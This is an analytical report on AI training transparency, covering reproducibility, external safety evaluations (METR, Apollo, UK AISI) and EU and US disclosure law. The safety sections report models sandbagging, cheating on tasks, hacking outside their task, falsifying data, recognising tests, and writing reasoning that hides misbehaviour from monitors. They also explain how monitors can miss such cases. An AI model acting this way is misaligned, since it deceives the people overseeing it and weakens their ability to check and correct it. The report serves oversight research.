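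The architecture is the easiest part to copy. In the company's test models, the number of layers determines almost every other dimension. The width, for example, is the number of layers times 256/3. The smallest model has 12 layers, a width of 1,024 and 365 million active parameters. Training it on 100 tokens per active parameter, the low end of the company's usual range for experiments, would take about 8 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. One chip at 20% utilisation could do that in under two days.

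A university group could approximately check some of Microsoft AI's design claims. For example, a version with experts in every layer, including one that all tokens share, used arithmetic about 3% more efficiently, but the company's layout trained in 82% of the time. An outsider with different data and test texts probably couldn't detect a 3% difference. The time difference is large enough to measure, but it also depends on the chips and Microsoft AI's training software.

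Rebuilding the whole model would require replacing its training data, and open data could replace only some of it. K2-V2's mathematics collection is about as large as Microsoft AI's, which has 0.3 trillion unique tokens. But K2-V2's academic papers total only 107 billion words, while Microsoft AI has 2.2 trillion tokens of science and technology. The size of a dataset is also a poor guide to whether it would work as a substitute, since the ranking of Microsoft AI's two data mixtures reversed as its models grew.

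Which guesses matter most depends on the result being reproduced. Someone trying to match the 97.0% on AIME might not need to rebuild the base model, because the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro predicts scientific text slightly better than that model does. The RL tasks would then be the hardest part to guess. Microsoft AI collected more than 5 million in science and mathematics, while DeepSeek used about 80,000 reasoning tasks for R1, so published recipes don't establish how many a replicator needs. The published difficulty limits help, because a replicator can apply them to any collection of problems.

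The pretraining data would matter most to someone trying to match the model's overall abilities, because it affects every later stage and a mistake could cost millions of dollars to correct. The missing filter thresholds matter least for building a capable model but more for interpreting its scores, since a replicator with a stricter filter could get a lower AIME score from an equally good model.

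Microsoft AI's report is therefore a good guide to designing a similar model and a partial guide to training one with RL, but it does not contain enough information to rebuild MAI-Thinking-1.

### Whether the parameters are enough

Many researchers work without the training data. With the parameters alone, they can rerun tests, study a model's internal workings, try to remove its safeguards and train it further. R1 had been downloaded 10.9 million times from Hugging Face by September 2025, and the replications above began from open-weight models or from R1's output. Open-weight models also tend to be stronger than fully open ones. The K2 team says that studying reasoning in weak base models yields little insight, and it claims only that K2-V2 "approaches" the performance of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model.

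The K2 team argues that releasing training data would help researchers explain their results. The team notes that the benefits of RL vary widely between studies, and suspects that this is because nobody can see what the base models learned in pretraining. The team has an interest in this argument because it is promoting a fully open model. But the case of the contaminated Qwen models supports the argument, since researchers needed extra experiments to find a likely reason why random rewards raised the models' scores. Repeating an experiment on base models from several companies can reveal that a result isn't general, but it usually can't identify which difference in the training data is responsible.

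Outsiders also can't fully test DeepSeek's most important claim, which is that R1-Zero is evidence that a model can learn to reason through RL alone, without examples of reasoning to imitate. In the notes to the Nature version, DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model had probably been trained on a good deal of reasoning, and that some web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. RL may have taught the model to reason, or it may mostly have strengthened patterns the model had already learned. Outsiders can check whether the base model sometimes reasons this way before RL, but they can't retrain it without those pages.

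Microsoft AI says its model learned to reason without worked examples and with little or no AI-written text in pretraining. If so, RL doesn't need AI-written examples to build on. But outsiders can't inspect the data to see how much AI-written text remained. K2-V2's data are public, but they can't settle the question because the K2 team deliberately included AI-written text in pretraining and examples of reasoning in mid-training. A fully open model that followed Microsoft AI's rule would be a better test.

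## Assessing safety from outside

Judging a safety claim rarely requires rebuilding the model, but it often requires some of the same missing facts. Developers tend to make the same few claims, and each depends on different information:

| Safety claim | Withheld facts it depends on |
|---|---|
| The model lacks a dangerous capability | whether training taught or suppressed the skill; whether a version without refusals exists; training compute |
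| It behaves well in new situations | the RL tasks, and when the developer wrote the tests |
| The developer filtered out hazardous knowledge | the data, the filter and the amount removed |
| Its written reasoning is reliable evidence | what the graders saw and rewarded during RL; sometimes the architecture |
| It is close to the previous model, so earlier findings still apply | the base model, RL tasks, graders and compute for both models |

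Graders are the programs and models that score attempts during RL. The total parameter count, which outsiders put much effort into estimating, matters little to the first four claims.

### Testing through an interface

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than black-box access, which lets them use a model only through an interface. With the parameters, auditors can search more effectively for inputs that defeat the safeguards, and train the model further to see what it could do if others modified it. Facts about training can suggest which tests to run and whether a good result is misleading.

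The opposing view is that auditors should test the finished system and worry less about what went into it, because the finished system is what helps or harms people. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) gives this view some support. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and claims that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". But it leaves open when auditors need more than the minimum, so it is compatible with much of what Casper and colleagues argue.

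The guarantee is too strong for a reasoning model, because auditors can try only a tiny fraction of possible requests and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, says it is "very difficult" to make results informative beyond the specific settings tested. Which view is right depends on the claim being assessed.

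### Dangerous capabilities and METR's evaluation of GPT-5

One success is enough to show that a model has a dangerous capability, but a failure shows much less, because the model may have refused or the tester may have used poor prompts. When SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran its longer tests on GPT-5's reasoning model in 2025, the version with safeguards refused every prompt. OpenAI also supplied a version trained to help with any request, which scored 0.825 on one of these tests, almost the same as the equivalent version of o3, GPT-5's predecessor. A tester with ordinary access would have seen only refusals, so Casper and colleagues are right about claims that a model lacks a capability.

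Special versions don't solve every problem. METR, a research nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, spent three weeks evaluating the same model. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, METR tentatively concluded that the model was unlikely to:

- make AI researchers more than ten times as fast
- seriously mislead researchers about its own capabilities, or sabotage AI development
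- spread copies of itself outside human control

METR added that these conclusions would probably survive some further development, such as an improvement no larger than the step from o3 to GPT-5.

Much of the evidence came from software tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% interval from 65 minutes to 4.5 hours. METR considered such abilities far from sufficient for the dangers on its list.

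That inference only works if the model was trying. Deliberate underperformance in a test is called sandbagging, and METR had not taken rigorous measures against it. An automated monitor did review 789 runs, including the model's written reasoning, and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. How reassuring this is depends on how often the monitor would notice a real case:

highest plausible sandbagging rate ≈ 3 ÷ (runs × share of cases the monitor would notice)

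This is the usual 95% limit when a search finds nothing, and it treats the runs as independent. If the monitor detects every case, the rate is probably below 0.4%. If it detects one case in ten, the limit is about 4%, and if it detects one in a hundred, about 38%. Nobody outside OpenAI could work out from the runs alone what share of cases the monitor detects, and that share could be very low if training taught the model to keep such plans out of its written reasoning.

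METR therefore asked OpenAI about training. OpenAI's card lists three assumptions that METR considered important, with examples of the assurances OpenAI gave:

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI told METR |
|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide relevant information or make the results misleading | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, and there was no direct training pressure to hide misaligned reasoning |
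| The model's ability to sandbag or sabotage research was unlikely to be a large jump | The measured capabilities fitted the trend in effective training compute, and there was no particular reason to expect the reasoning to be harder to monitor than METR would assume |
| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted the main results, and of no techniques or tools that would drastically improve performance |

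Effective training compute counts improvements in method as if they were extra computation.

After reviewing OpenAI's information, METR believed that faking the results without detection would have required an unlikely leap in ability. The assurances therefore supported all three conclusions, including the two that seem to be only about capability.

METR could not verify most of OpenAI's assurances through its tests. The assurance that nothing in training encouraged concealment covers all of RL, so checking it would require access to the graders and training records. OpenAI's account doesn't say that METR inspected either. The comparison with the trend depends on compute figures that OpenAI doesn't publish, and Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 estimate speculative. OpenAI's staff could also sincerely say they knew of no contrary evidence even if nobody had looked for any.

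Sato, who works at METR, wrote on LessWrong that METR had redacted some details of its "assurance checklist" from the published report, and that none of the redactions affected its conclusions.

The evaluation also came late. METR noted that the best time for precautions had passed before it got access, because the dangers it was assessing could arise from use inside OpenAI or from theft of the parameters.

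METR's later work suggests that this dependence on developers persists. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, and caught it cheating more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. Its time horizon was about 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

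### New situations and the revised Astra card

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and revised its alignment section six days later. Alignment here means how closely a model follows its developers' and users' intentions, for example by staying within its permissions.

On release day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) said that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. It cited a new set of tests and a simulation of coding work in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. It didn't explain how the tests related to training. Readers could tell that Astra had scored better on OpenAI's tests, but not whether OpenAI had trained it on those tests or close copies.

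On 9 September, OpenAI added an explanation of which tests it had built after training. The table gives failure rates for some of the tests, with what the revised card discloses about each:

| What the model should do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Relation to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a second model's refusal to allow a command | 5% | 0% | built after training |
| Respect warnings and access errors | 64% | 19% | built after training |
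| Leave planted targets alone during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% | no training tasks built specifically for this test |
| Report its coding work honestly | about four times Astra's rate | not compared with an earlier figure here | not stated |
| Avoid harmful actions in workplace software, with instructions on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% | OpenAI trained Astra to follow such instructions |

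After the revision, readers could rule out that Astra had trained directly on the first two tests, because those tests didn't exist when it was trained. The improvement from 64% to 19% is therefore reasonable evidence that Astra learned something more general than the answers to particular tests. But the tests could resemble its RL tasks, and OpenAI doesn't describe those tasks in enough detail for outsiders to judge how new the tests' situations were to Astra.

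OpenAI created the third test, known as a honeypot, after an incident recounted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in which its agents hacked into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security benchmark. OpenAI says that it did not build honeypot training tasks "specifically to target this evaluation or reproduce the incident". It did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, and it regards the honeypot as a check on whether the effect of those penalties carried over. Its statement about honeypot training tasks is weaker than a claim that it built the test after training, and does not rule out similar tasks built for another purpose.

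OpenAI also warned in the revision that a test without failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable elsewhere. In an example from the card, OpenAI's honeypot tested whether Astra would attack something outside its task and found no cases. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put Astra in simulated security exercises where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. There, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

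Astra often considered whether the institute's environment was simulated, so the 12% may overstate what it would do in reality. Suspecting a test can also make good results misleading. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Given these rates and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider Astra's low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence either way. OpenAI says readers can treat results affected by reasoning about evaluation much like results from contaminated tests.

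Tests of the finished system matter more than details of how it was made when assessing claims about new situations. The institute based its test on recent incidents and found a weakness that OpenAI's honeypot had missed. Outsiders still need information about training to interpret success on such tests. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment partly to the composition of its pretraining data and the grading during RL, but it describes neither well enough for outsiders to tell which change helped.

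### Written reasoning as evidence

Many of these tests rely on reading the model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought or CoT. This is useful evidence as long as training hasn't taught the model to leave things out. Three statements about OpenAI's models show how much the wording varies:

| Model | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | no direct training pressure to hide or obfuscate misaligned reasoning | OpenAI's assurance to METR |
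| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | OpenAI refrained from training against the chain of thought | METR's description of OpenAI's practice |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | "fairly confident that there are no significant direct CoT grading pressures" | OpenAI's system card |

None of these statements establishes that graders never saw the reasoning. The GPT-5 assurance rules out direct pressure to hide misaligned thoughts, but a grader could have read the reasoning and rewarded something else, such as clarity. The Astra statement is even more cautious. "Fairly confident" may be an honest description of what OpenAI's staff can know about a huge training run with many graders, but it does not assure readers that they checked every grader. The word "direct" also matters, because even a grader that sees only final answers can affect the reasoning indirectly by changing the parameters that produce it.

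It would be more useful for a developer to state which graders could read the reasoning and what those graders rewarded. For Astra, readers would particularly want to know how OpenAI detected the cheating it penalised. If the graders relied on the model's admissions in its written reasoning, the penalties could have discouraged those admissions as well as the cheating.

OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than Sol's when the model misbehaves, and that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. This control increased during RL, and OpenAI is still investigating why. The company is "quite confident" that changes in architecture are not responsible, but outsiders can't check this without knowing the architecture.

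METR had anticipated this difficulty in June. It found Sol's visible misbehaviour partly reassuring, because OpenAI could evidently catch it. METR wrote that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection.

Astra received 34 serious flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks, compared with 73 for Sol, a fall of 53%. The flags would have fallen by the same amount with no change in the true rate if the monitor had become 53% less likely to notice a serious case. There is no evidence that detection fell that much in this simulation, and OpenAI says that highly destructive actions are usually visible without the reasoning. Astra also did better on tests that score only the model's actions, so the improvement is probably real, but its size can't be determined from the flags alone.

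Outsiders can test some aspects of safety. METR (2025) found that when a model needed written reasoning to make use of a clue, an automated monitor could almost always tell from the reasoning that the model had used it. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence about hard tasks, meaning those a model can't do without it, than about easy ones. But Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could, so fewer tasks are now hard in this sense.

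Tests like these can show that a model's written reasoning is unreliable, but a model that passes them may still have had its reasoning influenced by training. Ruling that out requires information from inside the developer.

### Filtered data and gpt-oss

OpenAI says it filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing filters from GPT-4o. It doesn't say in its account of pretraining how the filters defined hazardous knowledge, how much text they removed or how much they missed. GPT-4o was an earlier model, so its filters may have worked less well on newer sources.

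Anyone can download gpt-oss, so outsiders can test what it knows. They could compare its accuracy on specialist biology with its accuracy on ordinary biology, then do the same for another open model of similar size. A weakness confined to the specialist questions would be consistent with filtering of the training data. Measuring how well the model predicts specialist papers, in bits per byte, would avoid mistaking a refusal to answer for ignorance. A suitably secure laboratory could also train the model further and see whether the missing ability appeared.

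None of these tests could identify the documents that OpenAI removed. The download contains the finished reasoning model, so a weak answer might reflect later safety training rather than the filter. The comparison model may also have had a filter. The clearest test would be to train two models on the same data, one with the filter and one without, but only someone with the data could do this.

OpenAI tried to train gpt-oss-120b to be dangerous, and the retrained model stayed below the company's risk threshold. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model already came close to the retrained model's score. This comparison supports OpenAI's claim that the release added little biological risk. It doesn't show that the filter worked, because an unfiltered model might have stayed below the threshold too.

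Filtering also matters less when a model can look things up. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to use a web browser, so the model can still reach documents that were removed from its training data. Tests of whether gpt-oss is dangerous should therefore use the finished system, including the browser, and can largely ignore the filter. But evaluators need access to the filter and the data to judge whether filtering is a safeguard worth requiring of other developers.

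Even the descriptions of closed models are becoming less detailed. In its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI mentioned safety classifiers that help keep harmful or sensitive content out of training. The training section of Astra's card says only that OpenAI filtered the data, "including to reduce personal information". OpenAI may well still use the classifiers, but readers can't cite that section as evidence that it does.

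### Findings carried over from an earlier model

METR claimed that its findings on GPT-5 would still hold after some further development, and outsiders can check roughly how long they did. GPT-5's time horizon was 1.5 times that of o3, and METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is about five times that of GPT-5. The latter ratio is approximate because METR had updated its set of tasks in the meantime, but Sol was clearly outside the margin METR had allowed and needed its own evaluation.

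Behaviour can change even more abruptly than capability. In one of Apollo's tests, Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000, but Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor. Anyone who assumed Astra would behave like Sol would have overestimated both how often it falsified data and how easy its reasoning was to monitor.

Findings about a model may not carry over to a different use of it, even when the parameters are the same. On 29 September, OpenAI updated Astra's card with an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Tests of Astra in a short coding session are limited evidence about these agents.

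Repeating the tests is usually better than arguing that two models are alike, although evidence of a shared base model can help outsiders decide which tests to repeat first. But nobody can test models that don't exist yet. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) notes that much of the report also considers "similar future models". To apply claims about those models, readers need to know what counts as similar, which depends on how Anthropic trains its models.

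### Confidential access in 2026

Developers increasingly show sensitive information to a few outsiders instead of publishing it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive facts that the company can't share publicly. The company wants evaluators to examine such information and publish their evidence and conclusions.

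This practice began before the promises of September 2026. For a review published in October 2025, Anthropic gave METR unredacted copies of a risk report and of a draft of its internal review of that report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* then assessed whole companies instead of individual releases. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read non-public evidence. They chose which of that evidence METR could disclose, but had no editorial control over the report.

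Evaluators can be critical under such arrangements. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the automated research section of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions.

Other evaluations have had less favourable terms. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR says that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time. Apollo had three days to test Astra and could read its reasoning on two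 of them.

In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further and embed evaluators inside their companies with access like an employee's. By late November, the arrangements were:

| Company | Evaluator | Subject | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | risks, incidents and company practices | started by 15 October, with six people |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | under way, with narrower access |
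| Anthropic | Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | model testing | early stage |
| OpenAI | Apollo | whether models could covertly work against their developers | agreement signed; six people for four months |
| OpenAI | METR | misaligned behaviour in the company's largest RL run | agreement signed |
| OpenAI | Transluce | the quality and coverage of alignment tests | agreement signed; six weeks |
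| OpenAI | Goodfire | the model's internal workings during training | agreement signed |

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR's staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction. METR has since published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November, though it doesn't say in its summaries whether the reviews drew on the new access.

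OpenAI's four agreements date from 16 November and have produced no published findings yet. In an earlier exercise, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring.

The Apollo agreement could fill the main gap in the GPT-5 evaluation. The blogger thezvi quotes the agreement's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The first claim Apollo will assess is that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers. METR had to rely on OpenAI's word for much the same claim in 2025, but OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo relevant training data and records of changes made during training. Apollo will also assess whether a model's reasoning about subversion would be detectable.

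thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of OpenAI's promise. They are short pilots, the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That criticism seems fair, since few employees work under such limits. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

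Even METR's access at Anthropic excludes the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors. When the issue justifies it, Anthropic generally tries to share the architecture after internal approval. This gap is minor for most safety claims, but it would matter if METR had to check a statement like OpenAI's that architecture did not cause a change in written reasoning.

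Confidential access has so far replaced publication for only a few safety questions at a few companies. It doesn't help anyone reproduce a result, because the evaluators publish their conclusions but not parameter counts or data mixtures. It also requires the public to trust the evaluators. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two already have a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators argued in an open letter against embedding firms that have other significant business with the developer.

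Developers can also refuse to let outsiders test their models. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had previously worked together. As long as access is voluntary, a developer can withhold any model from any evaluator, and only an audit required by law would change that.

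## Who gets to see the facts

Any outsider can ask a developer for a fact missing from its documents, and the law entitles some outsiders to an answer. The most detailed rules are in the European Union's AI Act and apply to general-purpose models sold in the EU, including the leading reasoning models. What someone can get under these rules depends on their role.

In the table below, a business customer is a company that builds the model into its own AI product or intends to. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The middle three columns show what the European rules provide for. Evaluators such as METR depend mostly on agreements with developers, and the last column gives examples.

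| Fact | Public | Business customer | AI Office | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | nothing | a range | the number, to two significant figures | by agreement |
| Expert layout | nothing | a short general description of the architecture | a detailed description of the architecture, for the largest models | by agreement; Anthropic normally withholds architecture from METR |
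| Tokenizer | no specific item | no specific item | no specific item | by agreement |
| Training tokens | one of three ranges | nothing | the number, to two significant figures | by agreement |
| Data mixture | kinds of source, without shares | kinds of source and how the developer processed the data | the same, plus a general description of subjects and languages | by agreement; OpenAI has promised Apollo relevant training data |
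| Decontamination | no specific item | no specific item | no specific item | by agreement |
| Training compute | nothing | nothing | the total, to two significant figures | by agreement; Anthropic wants evaluators to examine such information |

Developers give exact parameter counts and compute totals to the AI Office, not the public, and the Office usually has to request them first.

### Requests under the AI Act

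Article 53 of the Act contains the main duties. According to the July 2026 text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, a developer must keep a technical file for the authorities, give information to business customers, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Annex XI lists the minimum contents of the technical file, and Annex XII does the same for the customer information.

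Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI says in its summary for GPT-6 Astra that it has signed the Code. Meta refused to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, so a request to Meta should cite the Act itself.

The Code includes a *Model Documentation Form* with columns for who may see each item. Microsoft AI's published figures for MAI-Thinking-1 can illustrate how much detail each group would get if the company filled in the form. The token and compute figures below cover the base model, and the duration covers pretraining:

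| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Business customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 960 billion | 500 billion to 1 trillion | 500 billion to 1 trillion |
| Training tokens | 34 trillion | 30 trillion | nothing |
| Training compute | 7.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | order of magnitude only (10<sup>24</sup>) | nothing |
| Duration | about 21 days and 172,000 chip-days | less than 1 month | nothing |

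The form has no field for active parameters, but the AI Office could estimate them. Dividing 7.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> by 6 × 34 trillion gives 34 billion, close to the true 34.7 billion. A national authority with the coarser figures could only place it between about 6 billion and 56 billion.

Business customers have a stronger claim to the parameter count than the form reflects. The European Commission's *Annex XII* includes "the architecture and number of parameters" in its minimum information, but the form gives customers only a range. The top range, anything over 1 trillion, would cover Li's whole band for GPT-5.5. A customer who needs the number can cite the annex and the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), which acknowledges that following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. The developer can cite Article 53 in reply, since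 it also protects trade secrets.

Companies that have signed the Code must publish contact details for these requests. Customers can also ask for information that isn't on the form if they need it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations for their product and to meet their own duties under the Act. A good request therefore specifies the product, the decision that depends on the fact, and the duty the customer must meet. The developer normally has 14 days to reply. If it doesn't, the customer can complain to the AI Office under Article 89 of the Act.

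Members of the public have no such right. They can read the training-data summary and ask for more, and the Code encourages companies to consider publishing what they have documented. The best argument for answering these requests voluntarily is that the developer has already written the information down. Companies that follow the Code must have the documentation ready when they release a model and keep earlier versions for ten years, so they can't plausibly say that a parameter count would take too long to find.

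Asking the AI Office for the developer's file is unlikely to work. The Office must keep the file confidential, and it may not have a copy, because it can request only the items it strictly needs for its work at the time.

Open-source models are partly exempt. A developer that releases a model under a free and open licence, and publishes its parameters, architecture and information on use, doesn't have to keep the technical file or supply customers with information, but still has to publish the training-data summary. The exemption doesn't cover models classed as having systemic risk, which the Act defines as risk specific to the most advanced models.

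### The 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP threshold

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes systemic risk when a model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission, without waiting for a request, within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to reach it. The notification must include the developer's compute estimate and the method used to calculate it.

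The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. A listed model was probably trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, but the Commission can designate models below that threshold on other grounds.

The total depends partly on where one model ends and the next begins. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* explains that the Commission treats a model as the same model from its first large pretraining run through all later development and use. Reinforcement learning should therefore count, which could decide the matter for MAI-Thinking-1. The same definition may explain what OpenAI means by saying its Astra summary covers later releases "in the model lifecycle". On that reading, the summary would cover GPT-6.2 Astra if it came from the same pretraining run.

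The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. It can also change the threshold.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires companies that follow it to give the AI Office an unredacted Model Report on the risks of each model above the threshold. The report is due by the time the model goes on sale, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office agrees. It should cover developments that materially change the risks. The Code's examples include new architectures that make models much more efficient or capable, and written reasoning that has become harder for people to read. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information, which is close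 to the second example, so the AI Office may know more about the cause than the public does.

The public gets a summary of the Model Report only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and the company can remove sensitive commercial information from it. A reader who requests the summary should ask the company to mark what it removed. The Code's publication rules don't appear to require this, but marking the removals would let readers distinguish a fact the company removed from one it never wrote down.

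The Code also gives outside evaluators some claim to access for models above the threshold. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), companies must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless they have already shown that the model is comparably safe or can't find evaluators despite reasonable efforts. The evaluators should have adequate access, which could include the model's internal calculations, its output scores, its written reasoning and versions with the fewest safeguards. Only evaluators the company has already chosen can cite this when negotiating.

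### Asking about decontamination

Neither the form nor the public summary template has a field for decontamination, let alone one for RL tasks. The closest fields on the form cover how the developer selected its training and test data and how it processed them. The form's examples of processing include removing advertisements and splitting text into tokens. A developer could fill in both fields properly without mentioning benchmarks.

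Shen and colleagues found no law that addresses the overlap between tests and training data in generative AI. The closest they identify is a rule that training data for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in health care, should be as free of errors as possible. A regulator could treat test problems in the training data as errors, but that would stretch the wording, and the rule doesn't cover general-purpose models as such.

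Business customers probably have the best footing here, because they can ask for additional information about a model's capabilities. Suppose a company is choosing a model for a coding product on the strength of its SWE-Bench Verified score. It could ask:

- Did you compare your RL tasks with the benchmark's 500 problems, separately from the pretraining data?
- What method and threshold did you use, and how many tasks did you remove?
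- What does the model score on the problems for which you found no match?

The developer could reply that the customer doesn't need this to comply with the Act, and a regulator may or may not side with the customer. But it is harder to avoid answering these questions than a request for "information about contamination", which a developer could answer by saying that it filters its data.

For models with systemic risk, the AI Office can also request a detailed description of the developer's risk evaluations, including their results and strategies. If a developer relies on a test score to show that a model is safe, it would be natural for the Office to ask, as part of that request, whether the model was trained on the test.

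### California, New York and Illinois

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover the data's sources, the approximate number of data points, the use of synthetic data, how the data were cleaned and processed, and whether they include copyrighted or personal material. Of the five facts, the law covers only training data, and it does not require developers to disclose what share came from each source. A developer could mention decontamination under processing, but none of the requirements that Shen and colleagues list is specific to test problems or RL tasks.

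After industry objections, legislators made the bill vaguer, changing "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary" and allowing general ranges for the number of data points. As a result, the filings vary in detail. OpenAI posted a short document, and Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from Search to YouTube to Gemini. Anthropic's filing is the most detailed of the three, but Shen and colleagues consider none of them specific enough to protect personal data or copyright.

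AB 2013 is also a weak basis for demanding disclosure. It doesn't assign enforcement to any agency. California's Attorney General could sue under the state's unfair-competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, whereas European fines can reach 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover. A private claimant would have to show a financial loss caused by the missing disclosure, which is harder than showing a loss caused by the use of their work. xAI has sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to give up trade secrets and compels speech.

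California's SB 53, a law on catastrophic risk, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. With each new model, they must publish a report that covers matters such as its intended uses. The largest companies must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. None of this requires a developer to disclose any of the five facts. But if a developer says it is publishing a report because SB 53 applies to the model, readers learn that training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

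New York and Illinois were considering bills with a similar focus in mid-2025. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes them as frameworks for publishing safety protocols on the most severe risks and for annual outside audits. An auditor might see facts about training, but a published protocol needn't contain any. Anyone relying on New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315 should check the final wording for the compute threshold, the audit requirement and who receives the results, because such details can change a great deal before a bill becomes law, as they did with AB 2013.

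### Developers' reasons for secrecy

Developers usually give one of a few reasons for refusing a request for information, and each reason is much stronger for some facts than for others.

The most common reason for withholding is competition. In its complaint, xAI calls AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime that hands competitors a roadmap". This is a reasonable objection to publishing the expert layout, which a rival could copy directly and which Microsoft AI chose only after testing several designs. It also applies to some extent to exact figures on compute and tokens. Google has warned that rivals could combine such numbers, and the calculation of MAI-Thinking-1's active parameters above shows that they could. A rival would then learn how the developer balanced the model's size against the amount of training text, which is expensive to work out by experiment.

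It is harder to judge whether publishing the data mixture would help a rival. Microsoft AI's large-scale comparison of two mixtures was expensive, but the result seems to have depended on its particular sources, so a rival with different sources might gain little by copying the percentages.

Other facts would be of little use to a rival. A rival couldn't build the model from its total parameter count alone, and OpenAI has already announced roughly how many chips it used for Astra. OpenAI also publishes the tokenizer that Microsoft AI uses. The competition argument is weakest for decontamination, because a rival gains almost nothing from learning how many test problems another company removed. The main risk for the developer is that readers would trust its scores less.

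Bommasani and colleagues argue that greater transparency can advance competition as well as accountability and public trust, partly because it helps customers make better-informed choices. xAI could be right that disclosure would hurt it, even if disclosure made the market work better.

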